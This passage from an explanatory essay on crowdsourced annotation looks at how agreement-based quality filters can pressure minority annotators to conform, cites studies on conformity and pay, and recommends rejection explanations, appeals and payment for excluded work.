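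The threat of removal works the same way. In the 70/30 example, a member of group B who gave A's answer on 20 of the 40 contested jokes would score about 77%, above the 70% pass mark. If everyone in group B did this, the filter would remove hardly anyone, but support for A's answer on contested jokes would rise from 68% to about 82%. Comparing labels before and after filtering wouldn't reveal the change, because the annotators would never have given their honest answers.

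There is little evidence that annotators do this, and most of it is indirect. In an experiment reported in *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), 30% of people changed their answer after seeing that most of a simulated group disagreed, compared with 4% when most agreed. When nine out of ten disagreed, more than half changed. But the participants could see the majority's answers, and the questions had correct answers, so changing could be sensible.

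*Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014) describes an experiment in which 111 Mechanical Turk workers could propose a description of a vague image or vote for an existing one. As the pay for voting rose, the workers settled on a single description of each image. High pay for proposals produced five to ten descriptions. This suggests that pay can narrow the range of answers, although voting also takes less effort than writing.

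Small bonuses may have no effect. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) found that bonuses for accuracy didn't change crowdworkers' behaviour, even after the researchers increased them. None of these three experiments tested paying people to match a majority on a question of taste.

The survey by Huang and colleagues offers some evidence that annotators adapt to a buyer's rules. 41.5% of respondents said that when a task has a minimum response time, they spend the extra time on other things, and 17.1% said they would answer a question untruthfully if they feared their answer might be used against them. Some annotators probably also answer untruthfully to avoid failing an agreement check. A buyer can reduce this pressure by telling annotators that no opinion will affect their pay, and by scoring only questions with factual answers.

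### Explanations, appeals and pay for excluded work

Huang and colleagues recommend explaining every rejection and using paid qualification tasks so that buyers need to reject less of the main work. Turkopticon, an organization that campaigns for Mechanical Turk workers, asks buyers to set clear conditions for rejection, because a rejection stays on a worker's record permanently. Buyers can explain a rejection without revealing the answers to hidden questions. For example, an honest worker could dispute the statement "You answered 40 long texts in under two seconds each", and it wouldn't help a spammer pass next time.

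A buyer could let annotators appeal within, say, two weeks, and have the case reviewed by someone who didn't make the original decision. An annotator accused of careless work could explain a few of her answers, point out an ambiguous instruction or report a fault in the form. If she succeeds, the buyer should restore her labels as well as her pay and rating. If six out of eight appeals succeed, the buyer should also review everyone else the filter removed, since many honest people won't take the time to appeal.

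A buyer can leave an annotator's labels out of a dataset and still pay for them. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* advises paying removed annotators for the work they have done unless there is compelling evidence of excessive fraud. If each of the 100 annotators in the example earns 5 cents a joke for 100 jokes, the job costs $500. Using the unfair filter to remove the 30 members of group B would save the buyer $150, but only if the buyer could refuse to pay them.
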